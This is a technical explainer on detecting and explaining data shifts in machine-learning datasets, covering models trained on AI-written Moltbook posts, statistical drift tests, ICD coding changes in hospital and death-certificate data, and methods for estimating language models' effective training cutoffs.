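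### Models trained on other models' text

Some machine-written pages contain a chatbot's description of itself, so a new model trained on them might learn to introduce itself as another company's product. Its developer could also have caused the same mistake by training it on that product's answers. The wrong name alone is not enough to tell which happened, just as similar answers were not enough to tell whether DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's output.

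Comparing stages of training would give better evidence. If a base model already completes a chatbot's introduction with the other company's name, crawled text is a likely source, unless the developer added chatbot answers during pretraining. If the name appears only after post-training, the developer's own examples are the more likely cause, though the developer may not have known where they came from, because public question-and-answer datasets can contain another model's output. An unusual name would also be more informative than a common one like ChatGPT, which a model could easily pick up by accident because many web pages mention it.

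Researchers have tested more directly whether text from AI agents changes a model's behaviour. Moltbook is a site resembling Reddit where AI agents produce nearly all the posts, comments and votes, although their human operators seem to trigger much of the activity. For *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days, in January and February 2026. They then further trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on the posts, at three strengths, and other copies on an equal number of Reddit posts.

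The truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model rated answers to a separate set of questions from 1 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how safe and well-intentioned they were. The original model scored 36.6 for truthfulness and 93.1 for alignment.

| Training text and measure | Light training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
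| Moltbook, truthfulness | 23.1 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Reddit, truthfulness | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Moltbook, alignment | 90.6 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, alignment | 92.5 | 75.0 | 86.9 |

Truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 after training on AI-written Moltbook posts, but training on Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much, so most of the loss probably came from training a polished chat model on social-media posts of any kind. Only the Moltbook models became steadily less truthful with more training, which might reflect something particular to the agents' writing, but the difference between the Moltbook and Reddit models at the heaviest setting was under three points. The alignment scores followed no clear pattern, and their margins of error at the medium setting were 15 points or more.

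The Reddit posts used as the control may not all be human-written. They date from 2025, when people were already using chatbots to write posts, and any chatbot-written posts would make the two sources look more alike. Brach and colleagues also matched the number of posts but not their length. The experiment used one model and a high concentration of text from a single source, whereas such posts would be a tiny part of the data in pretraining.

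Moltbook could still leave unusual traces in a crawl. About 13% of its posts contained a link, most often to Moltbook itself, and some contained passwords or keys to other services. Links within a site do not raise its rank in Common Crawl's system, but they can help a crawler find more of its pages. Brach and colleagues recommend treating such sites like other unfiltered social media, with extra checks for leaked credentials and for many links back to the site.

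## Detecting a shift in the data and finding its cause

Researchers found many of the process shifts described so far because they knew roughly when to look or had kept an old copy of the data. A team running a model rarely has either advantage. It has to notice that its incoming data have changed, then find out whether the world changed or the way the data were recorded did. Statistical tests are good at detecting a change, but finding its cause usually takes information from outside the data.

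### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test measures how much two sets of data differ and the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This probability is the p-value, and researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

For a single numeric variable, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is

Z = the largest value, over all z, of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

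where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. Suppose 40% of a hospital's old glucose readings are at or below 100, but only 25% of the new ones are. If the gap is no larger anywhere else, Z is 0.15. With 1,000 readings in each set, any Z above about 0.06 is significant. With 100 in each, Z has to exceed about 0.19, so the same gap could be chance.

For categories such as diagnosis codes, the chi-squared test compares counts. Its statistic is

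X² = the sum, over all cells of the table, of (O − E)²/E,

where O is the observed count in a cell and E is the count expected if both periods had the same proportions.

Testing many variables separately leads to false alarms. If a team tested each of a model's 91 inputs every day at the 0.05 level, it would get four or five false alarms a day on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the team would flag an input only if its p-value were below about 0.00055.

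Separate tests can also miss a change in how variables relate to each other. If heart rate and temperature used to rise together and no longer do, each may still have the same distribution as before. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the variables at once. It uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two cases a and b, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is

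MMD² = average k within the old data + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between old and new.

If old and new cases resemble each other as much as cases within each set do, the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often shuffling gives a value at least as large. The basic method is slow on large datasets because it compares every pair of cases.

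Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, much as Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from. The classifier is trained on half of the cases and tested on the rest. If the test cases are split equally between old and new and nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Being right on 560 of 1,000 such cases would be 3.8 standard errors better than guessing. The cases it most confidently classifies as new can also suggest the cause, for example if they all have the same marker in one corner.

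### Which test to use

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these methods in *Failing Loudly*, using two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They changed the data by, for example, adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change. Images have too many pixels for most tests to work well, so they also tried compressing each image to a few numbers first. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that four of the methods detected.

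| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a model's class scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best summary of an image was the output of a model already trained to classify the images, which is convenient because a team that runs a classifier already has these outputs. The researchers were surprised that many separate tests, even after the Bonferroni correction, did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

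Detection rates depended heavily on the type of change. With 200 images, the method based on class scores detected 77% of the strongest rotations and similar distortions, but only 7% of the cases in which the researchers had removed images of one class. With 10,000 images, it detected 70% of those cases. A small amount of added noise went undetected 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

More recent comparisons have not found a single best test either. *ASK-NN* (2026) drew 250 artificial cases from each of two distributions. MMD and the older Hotelling's T² test performed best when the averages differed, while the paper's own nearest-neighbour test performed best when only the spread differed.

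Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, compared five tests at a more realistic scale, using artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the stronger changes, with false alarms in 3.2% of unchanged batches. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests flagged every batch, changed or not, because columns that resembled identification numbers differed between the reference and current samples even without the artificial changes. Neither of the two leading tests was reliable when the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of rows.

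Detection also depends on the choice of software. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source tools on aerial photographs. One of their models was 98.2% accurate on the collection it was trained on and 84.4% accurate on another. The tests generally detected this shift more often in batches of 64 images than in batches of 16, but some needed far more images than others, and results varied with the model that supplied the features. The main measure for batches was the share of shifted batches that a test flagged. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests that failed at Trendyol would have scored 100% on this measure, so a team choosing a tool should also run it on unchanged data to check for false alarms.

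### Small changes that add up

These tests compare two fixed sets of data, but some changes happen gradually. Suppose a hospital codes 100 cases of a disease a month, with a standard error of about 10, and the number then rises by two each month as coders change their habits. Comparing each month with the one before would almost never reveal the rise, because a difference of two is much smaller than the random variation between months.

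Cumulative-sum detection adds up small differences from a fixed baseline. In a common version for detecting increases, the running total starts at zero and is updated each month by the formula

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is this month's count, μ is the baseline, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. An alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. With μ = 100, k = 5 and h = 50, and ignoring random variation, S_t stays at zero for two months and then grows to 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64. The alarm sounds in the tenth month, when the hospital codes 120 cases. An alarm that required a single month's count to be three standard errors above the baseline would not sound until about the fifteenth month.

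A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The method also needs a baseline from a stable period. If the team updates the baseline every few months, a slow enough change will become part of it.

### Mapping the years in MIMIC-IV

A team can also look for shifts before it builds a model. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, tested whether this would show when models were likely to fail. They used 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The inputs were patients' basic details and their diagnosis and procedure codes, with the codes grouped into broad chapters that cover both ICD-9 and ICD-10. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, which happened in 2.91% of cases.

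The researchers drew a heatmap showing how common each group of codes was in each year, and a map on which each year is a point. To make the map, they compressed the data to three dimensions, estimated each year's distribution and measured the difference between every pair of years. They then positioned the points so that the distances between them matched these differences as closely as possible. Gradual change appears on the map as a trail of points and sudden change as a gap.

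The map had two groups of years, which split at about the time of the move to ICD-10. The heatmaps showed which codes had changed. For instance, "other procedures" and cardiovascular procedures became less common, while imaging became more common. Because these changes coincided with a new classification, they suggest that coders were putting the same kinds of care under different headings.

Next, the researchers trained a separate model on each year's data and tested it on every year. The models generally did better when the training and test years were on the same side of the break. In the study of insurance claims by Lee and colleagues, the new codes could have changed the outcome as well as the inputs. In this study, the outcome was death in hospital, which doesn't depend on the coding system, so a change in outcome labels can't explain the results. New input codes are the most likely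 explanation, though changes in patients or treatment may have contributed.

To measure how well the map matched the models' performance, the researchers grouped the years into two clusters by their data, then again by model performance. The two groupings were nearly the same. In one case, the data clusters were 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and the performance clusters differed only in placing 2014 with the later years. The match was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons.

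This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all 24 comparisons concern the same 12 years and the same break. The significance test also treats the years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Two unrelated breaks placed at random among 12 consecutive years would be close enough to pass this test about a quarter of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

The map also included data from all 12 years, so the study shows that the data and the performance changed at about the same time, but not that the map would have given a warning. A fairer test would redraw the map each year using only the data available then. Even an immediate warning would have helped little here, because a hospital learns within days or weeks whether a patient died there. The method could be more useful for outcomes that take years to appear, such as cancers missed by screening.

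The dates are also uncertain, because MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year period for each admission. Fernández-Narro and colleagues assigned each admission a single year, which can be wrong by one year in either direction. They therefore treated 2014 as the dividing point, although American hospitals changed codes in October 2015. They warn that assigning single years may have made the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same conclusions using the three-year periods.

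### Harmful and harmless shifts in Toronto

A statistically significant shift in the data may not harm a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which should be random, and found that the sixes in the two parts slanted differently. The difference was far too large to be chance, but it did not harm the classifier. To check for harm without much labelling, they suggest labelling the cases that look most typical of the new data and measuring the model's accuracy on those.

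According to *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), much of the research on detecting shifts is not designed to find those that change a model's performance. But *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which included X-rays from the emergence of COVID-19, found that monitoring performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed.

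Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for harmful shifts in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they compared the model's predictions for earlier and later patients using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. This method had worked best on artificial changes and did not require knowing which patients had died.

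In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates damage to the heart muscle, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when the number of tests for BNP (a sign of heart strain) and D-dimer (a sign of blood clots) changed. Changes in how often staff ordered a test therefore had a detectable effect on this model, but the new measuring method did not. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn from doctors' decisions to test as well as from the results.

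The BNP and D-dimer changes coincided with worse predictions for some patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 among those with diseases of the nervous system. These are among the largest drops across many small groups, so they probably overstate the typical loss. The paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes, first putting the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, then reversing them.

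An earlier version of the study, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, called a shift harmful if its p-value was below 0.05, which means only that the shift was detectable. By that definition, the shift to patients aged 45 to 64 was harmful, even though the model's AUROC did not fall for them. The published version also measures performance after each shift, which requires knowing which patients died. A hospital can therefore use the detector to decide when to check its model, but it still needs patient outcomes to know whether the shift did any harm.

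A detector that uses the model's scores does not detect changes that leave those scores unaffected. This is an advantage if the model hardly depends on troponin, but the detector would also miss the change in the earlier coding example, which affected only the labels. A team has to monitor the labels as well to notice such a change.

Whether a test finds a shift also depends on the length of the period it covers. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the years before it, but when they tested 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

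They also report that retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44, compared with leaving it unchanged. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such a large drop in performance would be surprising, so the figure may be a misprint.

### Illness or coding?

Suppose the hospital in the coding example has 2,000 records a month, and coded cases rise from 100 in one month to 180 in the next. If the old rate of 5% is well established, the standard error is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7 cases, and the rise of 80 is about 8.2 standard errors. If the hospital has only one earlier month for comparison, the standard error is larger because it must include the chance variation in both months' counts, and the rise is about 5 standard errors. Chance is not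 a plausible explanation in either case.

But the test cannot show whether illness or coding changed. More records would make the hospital more certain that something had changed, but would not help it choose between the two explanations.

Double coding can show how much of a rise in recorded cases comes from a new coding rule. Suppose a hospital's monthly count rose from 100 to 180 after the rule changed. The hospital takes 500 records and has coders label each one under both the old rule and the new one. They find 25 cases under the old rule and 45 under the new. The patients are the same, so only the rule can explain the difference. Multiplying the old monthly count of 100 by 45/25, or 1.8, gives 180, so the new rule accounts for the whole rise.

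If the ratio had been 1.2, the rule would have explained a rise from 100 to only 120 cases. The remaining 1.5-fold increase (180/120) would have needed another explanation, such as more illness or more thorough testing.

A sample of 500 records gives only a rough estimate of the ratio. If every case under the old rule is also a case under the new one, the 95% range is about 1.4 to 2.4. At the lower end, about 35 of the extra 80 cases would remain unexplained. With 5,000 records and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.0.

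### Double-coded death certificates

The United States carried out a very large exercise of this kind when it began using ICD-10 for death certificates in 1999, 16 years before hospitals adopted it for diagnoses. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 certificates from 1996, 80% of that year's deaths. Each already had an underlying cause of death under ICD-9, and the researchers assigned another under ICD-10, mostly by software. For each cause i they calculated a comparability ratio,

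C_i = deaths assigned to cause i under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to cause i under ICD-9.

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 0.6982, meaning about 30% fewer deaths were assigned to them under ICD-10 than under ICD-9. Pneumonia is often the last stage of another illness, and when a certificate lists both, the ICD-10 rules more often make the other illness the underlying cause. A model perfectly calibrated to predict pneumonia deaths under ICD-9 would therefore have predicted about 43% too many under ICD-10, even if the same people had died in the same way.

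Septicemia, or blood poisoning, rose from 17,791 deaths to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. Statisticians use such ratios to join the old and new series. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of multiplying the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19 before comparing them with the 1999 figure. The result is 377, so a count of 377 in 1999 would mean no real increase.

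The comparability ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536. Under ICD-9, a death from "Alzheimer's-type dementia" counted as presenile dementia, but under ICD-10 any mention of Alzheimer's counts as Alzheimer's disease. Doctors were using such terms increasingly often, and Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998. The estimate is higher because the certificates had changed, while both sets of coding rules stayed the same. A comparability ratio can therefore become outdated, so it is best to double-code records from as close to the change as possible.

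Ratios can also vary between groups of patients. The CDC warns that the national ratios may not apply to deaths broken down by age, race or sex. The coding example had the same problem with old and young patients.

Individual labels can change even when the ratio is near 1. If 30 deaths leave a category of 100 and 30 others enter it, the ratio is 1, but a model trained on the old labels is now wrong about 60 people. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2,296,922 double-coded deaths to measure how well the two revisions agreed on individuals. Its estimates of sensitivity, the share of deaths in a category that the other revision also places there, ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. Researchers who want to repair a model's labels therefore need the double-coded records as well as the ratios.

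The study of 1996 deaths was incomplete because the software rejected about 20% of certificates, and people had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the results came out. The missing certificates included many with rare or complicated causes. Errors in the software's tables also put some deaths from hepatitis and tuberculosis in the wrong categories, so the ratios for those diseases reflected both the new rules and mistakes in applying them.

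A more basic limit of double coding is that it starts from a finished record. If a new rule leads doctors to write different things on the certificate, both sets of coders will read the changed text, and the comparison will miss the effect. Double coding also requires people who can still apply the old rule, which is difficult if the rule was never written down or coders gradually changed how they interpreted it. In that case, a hospital could have today's coders label records from several years ago and compare the results with the original codes. If they find 45 cases where the earlier coders found 25, coding practice has changed, even if the manual has not.

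### Changelogs and device records

A team can double-code only if it knows or suspects that a rule changed. A dated list of changes to equipment, software and rules is the quickest way to identify a change that may be responsible. Information stored with each record can serve the same purpose, as with the software version in the image headers from the Scottish mammography machines.

Few datasets come with such a list. The experts Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which version of a dataset they had, what had changed and why. The machine-learning researchers mostly brought up versions, while the clinicians were more concerned about how devices were calibrated. *Datasheets for Datasets*, the best-known proposal for documenting datasets, had 574 citations when the group wrote its paper, but nearly all the citing papers mentioned the idea without producing a datasheet.

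Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, offer a questionnaire for data from online platforms, with questions about what the platform was like at the time of collection, how its terms of service affected the data and how the collection period might have mattered. The answers would help someone interpret a dataset collected over a few weeks. A dataset that covers ten years needs more than one description of the platform, and the researchers who fill in the form may not know when the platform changed.

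Even a complete log shows only that two things happened at about the same time, not that one caused the other. Any good log of the Toronto laboratories would have included the troponin upgrade, which had no detectable effect on the model. A log as long as Google's list of search changes contains too many possible causes. Logs are also likely to include only deliberate changes, so the errors in the death-certificate software would not have appeared in one until someone had found them.

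### Sites that did not change

Another way to separate the effect of a new rule from a real rise in illness is to compare the hospital with others that kept the old rule. Suppose coded cases at the hospital rise from 100 to 180, while those at three neighbouring hospitals rise by 20%. If the hospital would have followed the same trend without the new rule, it would have had 120 cases. The new rule then raised the count by a factor of 180/120, or 1.5, and something that affected all four hospitals caused the 20% rise.

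Researchers applied the same reasoning to Parler, with Twitter as the comparison. It works best when many sites make the same change on different dates, as happened with the Scottish mammography machines. The Toronto data might allow this kind of comparison, since two of the seven hospitals upgraded their troponin test in the same month.

The comparison fails if the control sites changed too. Hospitals may buy software from the same company and receive the same update in the same week. A national change such as the move to ICD-10 leaves no American hospitals for comparison, and hospitals in other countries have different patients and payment rules. The sites can also affect each other. If the first hospital opens a specialist clinic, it may attract patients from its neighbours, raising its count and lowering theirs. The comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the new rule.

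Control sites have to be similar to the affected sites as well as unaffected by the change. Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at Toronto's academic hospitals worked at its community hospitals, but not the other way round. A wave of illness might well affect the two groups differently. It helps to check that the sites followed similar trends for several years before the change, but this does not guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar without the change.

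### Outcomes that the rule could not affect

Sometimes the best comparison is another outcome at the same hospital, one that the suspected cause could not have affected. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. In the coding example, a new coding rule cannot change blood test results or the number of deaths. A real 80% rise in patients with the disease should increase both abnormal test results and deaths, so if these stay level while coded cases rise by 80%, the coding has probably changed.

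The control must be something a real change would have affected. In the death-certificate study, the ratios for suicide and homicide were very close to 1, so a jump in either between 1998 and 1999 would probably not have come from the new classification. But suicide and homicide counts can't be used to check whether a fall in pneumonia deaths was real, because pneumonia has little effect on them. The total number of deaths is a better check. Recoding moves deaths from one cause to another and leaves the total unchanged, while a real 30% fall in pneumonia deaths would lower it, unless more people died of something else.

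Similarly, the share of patients in MIMIC-IV who died in hospital stayed stable while the recorded mix of diagnoses and procedures changed. This makes it less likely that the hospital suddenly had much sicker patients, although better treatment could have hidden such a change.

Small numbers can make a negative control useless. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 2,000 patients have the disease each month and 5% of those 200 die, which is 10 deaths a month. An 80% rise in illness would raise deaths to 18, only about 2.5 standard errors above 10. A 20% rise would add two deaths a month, too few to distinguish from chance without many months of data.

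A coding rule can also affect outcomes that seem unrelated to it. If a diagnosis code triggers a treatment reminder, a broader coding rule will lead to more prescriptions, which will make it look as if more people are ill. The number of blood tests would be misleading in the same way if the new rule asks doctors to confirm a diagnosis with one. The share of abnormal results would also be misleading, because doctors who test more people usually find a smaller share of them ill. A hospital could avoid these problems by using only tests that it gives to every patient on admission.

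Gradual and undocumented changes are the hardest to explain. Cumulative-sum detection may show that coding rates have risen, but the alarm comes some time after the rise began, so it doesn't give a date to look up in a log. Control sites are also less useful, because they will have changed in their own ways over several years. Recoding a sample of old records still works if the hospital has kept the original notes and not just the codes.

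## Detecting the artifact in a trained model

A change in the records does not always change a model's behaviour, as with the new troponin test in Toronto, so researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether a recording process has left an artifact in it. The easiest tests show when performance dropped but give only weak evidence of the cause. The most convincing ones change a single cue or retrain the model without the suspect data.

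### Evaluation by date

Researchers can train a model on the data available at each date and test it on every later period. The results form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test period. In this invented example, each model learned from one year's records, and the figures are AUROCs:

| Training year | Tested on 2013 | Tested on 2014 | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
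| 2013 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2014 | – | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2015 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The models trained in 2013 and 2014 both perform worse in 2015, while the model trained in 2015 does well. Something that a new model could learn, such as a form, a code or a device, changed that year. If the change had been gradual, older models would have lost more, perhaps 0.02 for each year since training. If the 2015 model had also done badly, the outcome would have become harder to predict, for instance because the hospital had stopped recording a useful measurement.

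In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) built such grids from six sources of medical data. The clearest steps were in the results from American cancer registry data, which the models used to predict whether patients would be alive five years after diagnosis. For lung cancer, the AUROC of newly trained models jumped in 1983, when the registries introduced a scheme for coding how far a cancer had spread. It jumped again in 1988, when a second scheme replaced the first. The AUROC of several models trained under the second scheme then dropped sharply around 2003, when the registries stopped using that scheme.

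Models trained on all the years since 1975 avoided a drop in performance that affected models trained on only the latest four years, even when the number of patients was the same. The models trained on all the years had probably also learned to make predictions without the scheme. In national data on hospital patients with COVID-19, by contrast, performance rose and fell smoothly, and models trained on recent months did better than those trained on all the data.

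The shape of the loss is only a clue, because a pandemic can also cause a step and coders can change their habits slowly. Vague dates can also turn a step into a slope. Performance looked stable in MIMIC-IV, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the database's three-year date ranges may have smoothed the results. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses the same database without guessing individual years. It trains on patients from the periods up to 2016 and tests separately on 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. This split avoids assuming more precision than the dates have, but it can't locate a step inside a period.

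*TiC-LM* (2025) extends the grid to language models, with separate results for Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and software documentation. It also separates changed from unchanged Wikipedia text. The unchanged text is a control, since a model that does worse on both kinds has a more general problem than outdated facts.

### Which version of a page a model fits best

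A language model trained on several crawls may have learned from many versions of the same Wikipedia page. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, developed a way to tell which version it fits best. They collected 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version:

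perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p_i).

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest to get P(m). They then rescaled the averages so that the best month scored 0 and the worst scored 1:

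r(m) = (P(m) − P_min)/(P_max − P_min).

Averages of 12.0, 11.4 and 11.8 would become 1, 0 and 0.67. The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. Rescaling lets the curves of different models fit on one chart, but it can make a shallow minimum look as decisive as a deep one.

The method gave the right answer where the researchers knew what to expect. Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, had a clear minimum in perplexity on Wikipedia text from March 2020. On *New York Times* articles, their perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end.

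RedPajama's model fitted the Wikipedia pages of mid-2019 best, even though its training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. To find out why, the researchers searched the training data for documents that closely resembled any version of the 5,000 pages, and matched each one to the month whose version it was closest to. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and the largest concentration was around 2019.

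These old versions came from Common Crawl, because a new crawl also collects old text. A crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2016. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other sites. A model trained on it best fitted the versions of Wikipedia pages from about January 2020.

Deduplication should have removed most of the copies, but it missed copies with small differences. RefinedWeb contains two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. In C4, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differ only in spacing. RedPajama's crawl data even contains ten exact copies of the article on Adam Sandler. The training data included the 2023 dump, but its version of an article was usually a single copy among many older ones.

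Models with different training data had minima at different dates on the same pages, so the main result can't arise just because some versions of a page are easier for any model to predict. Model size made little difference, and 100 pages were enough to find the same minimum, though 50 were not. But the test measures how well a model fits the wording of a page, so a model could fit the 2019 wording best and still have learned about a 2022 election from the news.

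### Newer language models

The same gap appears in later models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models whose training data ran to December 2023. It also used a second probe, which gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and compares the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. The table shows the first year for which the past tense was less likely.

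| Model | Best-fitting Wikipedia pages | First year without the past tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 2022 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the Wikipedia dates as poor estimates of when the training data ended. The dates were wrong by 2.71 years on average across 13 models, compared with 0.85 years for the verb test. However, Cheng's group was measuring which version of one source had the most influence, so the gap is a finding as well as an error. At least eight months of each gap was also unavoidable because the Wikipedia pages stop at April 2023.

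The evidence linking the verb test's results to the training data is better. OLMo 2's developers trained it in two stages on different text. The year the test gave for the 1B model moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, while the year implied by counts of the same phrase in the training text moved from 2020 to 2024.

Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token, which many commercial services do not provide. Outsiders can instead ask the model about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A change-point algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score shifted, with a penalty for each extra date to limit how many it found. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until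 December 2024, and 0.05 for later events.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate stages of training, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. Five models from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot) have a first break within the same week of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all four companies ended a training stage that week. More likely, the questions became harder at that point, or a source that all four companies used had changed.

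Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 28.7% of questions in the first period and 95.1% in the last, so part of its drop in performance may come from post-training that taught it not to answer questions about recent events.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all on financial facts that became public that month. They fitted a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to each model's monthly accuracy. To control for question difficulty, they gave the same questions to four models from the older Qwen2.5 family, whose accuracy mostly stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Recent models' accuracy declined significantly more than that of these controls, so harder questions can't fully explain the decline.

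OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues found that its accuracy reached the low plateau in June. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low plateau in June 2026, Anthropic's stated cutoff. Such a long decline could arise even if the company collected all its data on one day, because people go on writing about an event for months, and a crawl made soon after the event misses most of that text. The date also varied by subject, as Haiku 5.5 reached its low plateau in March for market prices and in August for economic policy.

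A difference in how well known the test items are can also look like a cutoff. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that none of a model's 324 answers about drugs approved in America between 2024 and 2026 were right, while 53% of its answers about household names such as Tylenol were. An earlier version of the paper described this gap as a boundary in time. But most new drugs are obscure, so a fairer comparison would use equally obscure drugs from before the cutoff.

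### Splitting a loss between inputs and labels

When a model starts to fail, a team will want to know how much of the added error comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for young patients and 20% for old ones, and 20% of patients are old. The overall error rate is 8%. Then the share of old patients rises to 60%, and a new coding rule doubles both error rates, to 10% and 40%. The overall rate rises by 20 points, to 28%.

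The rate rose 20 points, from 8% to 28%. The change in patients alone would have raised it by 6 points, to 14%, and the change in the rule alone would have raised it by 8 points, to 16%. The remaining 6 points come from the two changes together, because the new rule raises the rate more when more patients are old.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide such a loss using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly. It introduces the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

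- The change in patients adds 6 points if it comes first (from 8% to 14%) and 12 if it comes second (from 16% to 28%), so its share is 9.
- The new rule adds 8 points if it comes first (from 8% to 16%) and 14 if it comes second (from 14% to 28%), so its share is 11.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* always changes the inputs first, which would give shares of 6 and 14, and then looks for subgroups with large losses. Both divisions are valid, but a report that gives only one should state which change came first.

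No hospital has data in which only one thing changed, so the method simulates such data by reweighting real cases. In the example, each old patient from before the change would get a weight of 3, and each young patient from that period a weight of 0.5. When there are many variables, a classifier trained to tell the two periods apart can supply the weights.

The weights work only if every kind of case in the new data also occurs in the old. This seriously limits their use for process shifts. For example, no weighting of the CareVue records at Beth Israel Deaconess could have produced MetaVision's new item numbers. The researchers also assume that they have observed every relevant variable and know how the variables affect one another. Zhang and colleagues show that the same loss can be attributed entirely to the inputs or entirely to the labels, depending on whether the inputs cause the labels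 or the labels cause the inputs.

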